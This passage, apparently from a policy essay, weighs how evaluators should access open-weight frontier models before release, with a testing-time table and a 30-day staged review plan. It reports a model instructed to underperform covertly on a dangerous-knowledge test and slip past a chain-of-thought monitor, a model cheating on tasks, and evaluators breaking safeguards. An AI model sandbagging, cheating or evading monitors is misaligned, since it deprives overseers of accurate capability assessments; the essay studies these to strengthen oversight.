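This formula still covers only models that are dangerous to publish. Evaluators could also train a safe model into a dangerous one, using data or skills that few attackers have. With *r* at 5%, safe models are 19 times as common as dangerous ones, so this omission matters a great deal. The copy's advantage in the example disappears if leaking one of these modified models does about half as much harm as releasing a dangerous model. Even an evaluator with a copy of the weights should therefore do its most hazardous training on the developer's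 servers, if the interface allows it.

### How long evaluators have had

Time limits what evaluators can find on any route. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected published testing times with the help of an AI model and some spot checks. The list leaves out the many evaluations whose length nobody disclosed, so it may not be typical. These are the main entries for 2025 and 2026:

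| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
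| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Only the access period for GPT-5 comes close to the 20 business days that the European Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most tests. METR received access four weeks before the model's release. It shared preliminary results on 1 August 2025, which left OpenAI six days to act on them before the launch.

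A short test can still prove that a problem exists, but ruling one out takes longer. SC World reports that AISI got past the safeguards on the launch version of Claude Fable 5 for single requests within a few hours and extended the attack to multi-step tasks after about two days. But according to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. When AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could evade monitoring, it did not test the model working as an agent, and it said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

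Setup time can reverse the ranking of routes. Suppose *d* grows steadily with testing time and reaches its full value after 20 working days. A 30-day review, the longest that Executive Order 14409 allows, contains about 21 working days. If the remote interface is ready after three days, evaluators have 18 left, and it scores 0.54. If the copy takes ten days to install, they have 11 left, and it scores 0.43. The copy has to be running within about seven working days to score higher than the remote interface. This probably overstates the penalty for a late start, since the first days of testing tend to reveal more than the last. The facility can avoid most of the delay by installing and testing its software before the 30 days begin.

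### A 30-day staged review

One way to balance these risks is to begin remotely and give evaluators deeper access only if early results call for it. For an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, a staged review could look like this:

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| Before the review | The developer hashes the release files and uses them to make a safeguards-removed version and a 4-bit copy. Evaluators try their software on a public model through the same interface. Both sides write down which results will trigger deeper access and reserve a room and servers on the developer's premises. |
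| 1 to 3 | Evaluators record token probabilities, prompt the safeguards-removed version, and check the interface by recovering a skill the developer has deliberately locked. |
| 4 to 12 | Evaluators fine-tune the model remotely for biology and hacking, with tools and without a content filter. |
| 13 | Both sides compare the results with the written triggers. |
| 14 to 24 | If a trigger has fired, evaluators work on site with full fine-tuning, gradients and changes to activations. If not, they continue remotely with other training methods. |
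| 25 to 30 | Evaluators retest anything the developer has changed and write their report. The developer waits for it before deciding whether to publish. |

In the remote stage, if each fine-tuning run and its tests take six hours on two eight-chip servers, four servers working day and night can complete 72 runs in nine days. That is enough to try two training recipes 30 times each, with 12 runs left for checks. Full fine-tuning in the second stage would need about 15 of these servers for a single run.

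Reasonable triggers for deeper access would include a score within an agreed margin of the danger threshold and a much larger gain from fine-tuning than in a comparable public model, which might mean the model had been hiding an ability. Evaluators should also get deeper access if they can't recover the locked skill. The second stage should normally take place on site. A government facility should receive a copy only if the remaining question needs classified knowledge, and the facility would have to be ready before day 1.

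The last six days matter because developers often make late changes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness that AISI found in GPT-5.5, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration.

### The case against staging

Staging can fail because it relies on the weaker tests to show when stronger ones are needed. When a remote test misses a danger, the result usually looks clean, so it doesn't trigger a stronger test.

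In the earlier figures, remote tests miss 40% of dangerous models, and testing a copy of the weights would catch half of those. Suppose early results lead the developer to send a copy for half of the dangerous models that the remote tests miss. The staged review then catches 70% of dangerous models and scores 0.697, compared with 0.784 for sending a copy at the start. To match that score, early results would have to trigger a copy for 94% of the dangerous models that the remote tests missed.

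A model that underperforms on purpose makes this harder. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading its chain of thought caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model underperformed covertly. Astra was following instructions, and the monitors observed the model without retraining it. Fine-tuning in the remote stage might still have exposed what Astra was hiding, but evaluators shouldn't rely on a low score or an innocent-looking transcript to show that a model lacks an ability.

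Even an honest disagreement about scoring could decide whether a trigger fires. METR estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. A developer that wanted to avoid a site visit could argue for the lower figure.

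Staging reduces the number of copies. If one review in five leads to a transfer, the average chance of a leak falls from 2% to about 0.5%. That reduction makes staging worthwhile for copies, especially if the test versions are unusually dangerous. It is a weak reason to delay deeper access on the developer's premises, where staging mainly saves staff time.

It would be safer to require on-site testing for any model that might be among the most capable open ones, whatever the remote tests find. For weaker models, the developer could randomly select some of the reviews without a trigger for on-site testing too. If a quarter were selected, on-site tests would reach 62.5% of the dangerous models that the remote stage missed, up from 50%, and a developer couldn't avoid them just by producing clean early results.

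Regular access between launches would also ease the time pressure. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR reviewed four companies outside any launch schedule, and it tentatively planned to do so again in late 2026. Such reviews would help with open weights only if they included a fine-tuning programme. Evaluators who had already retrained a model's early checkpoints could then start the 30 days with working tools and a good idea of where to look.
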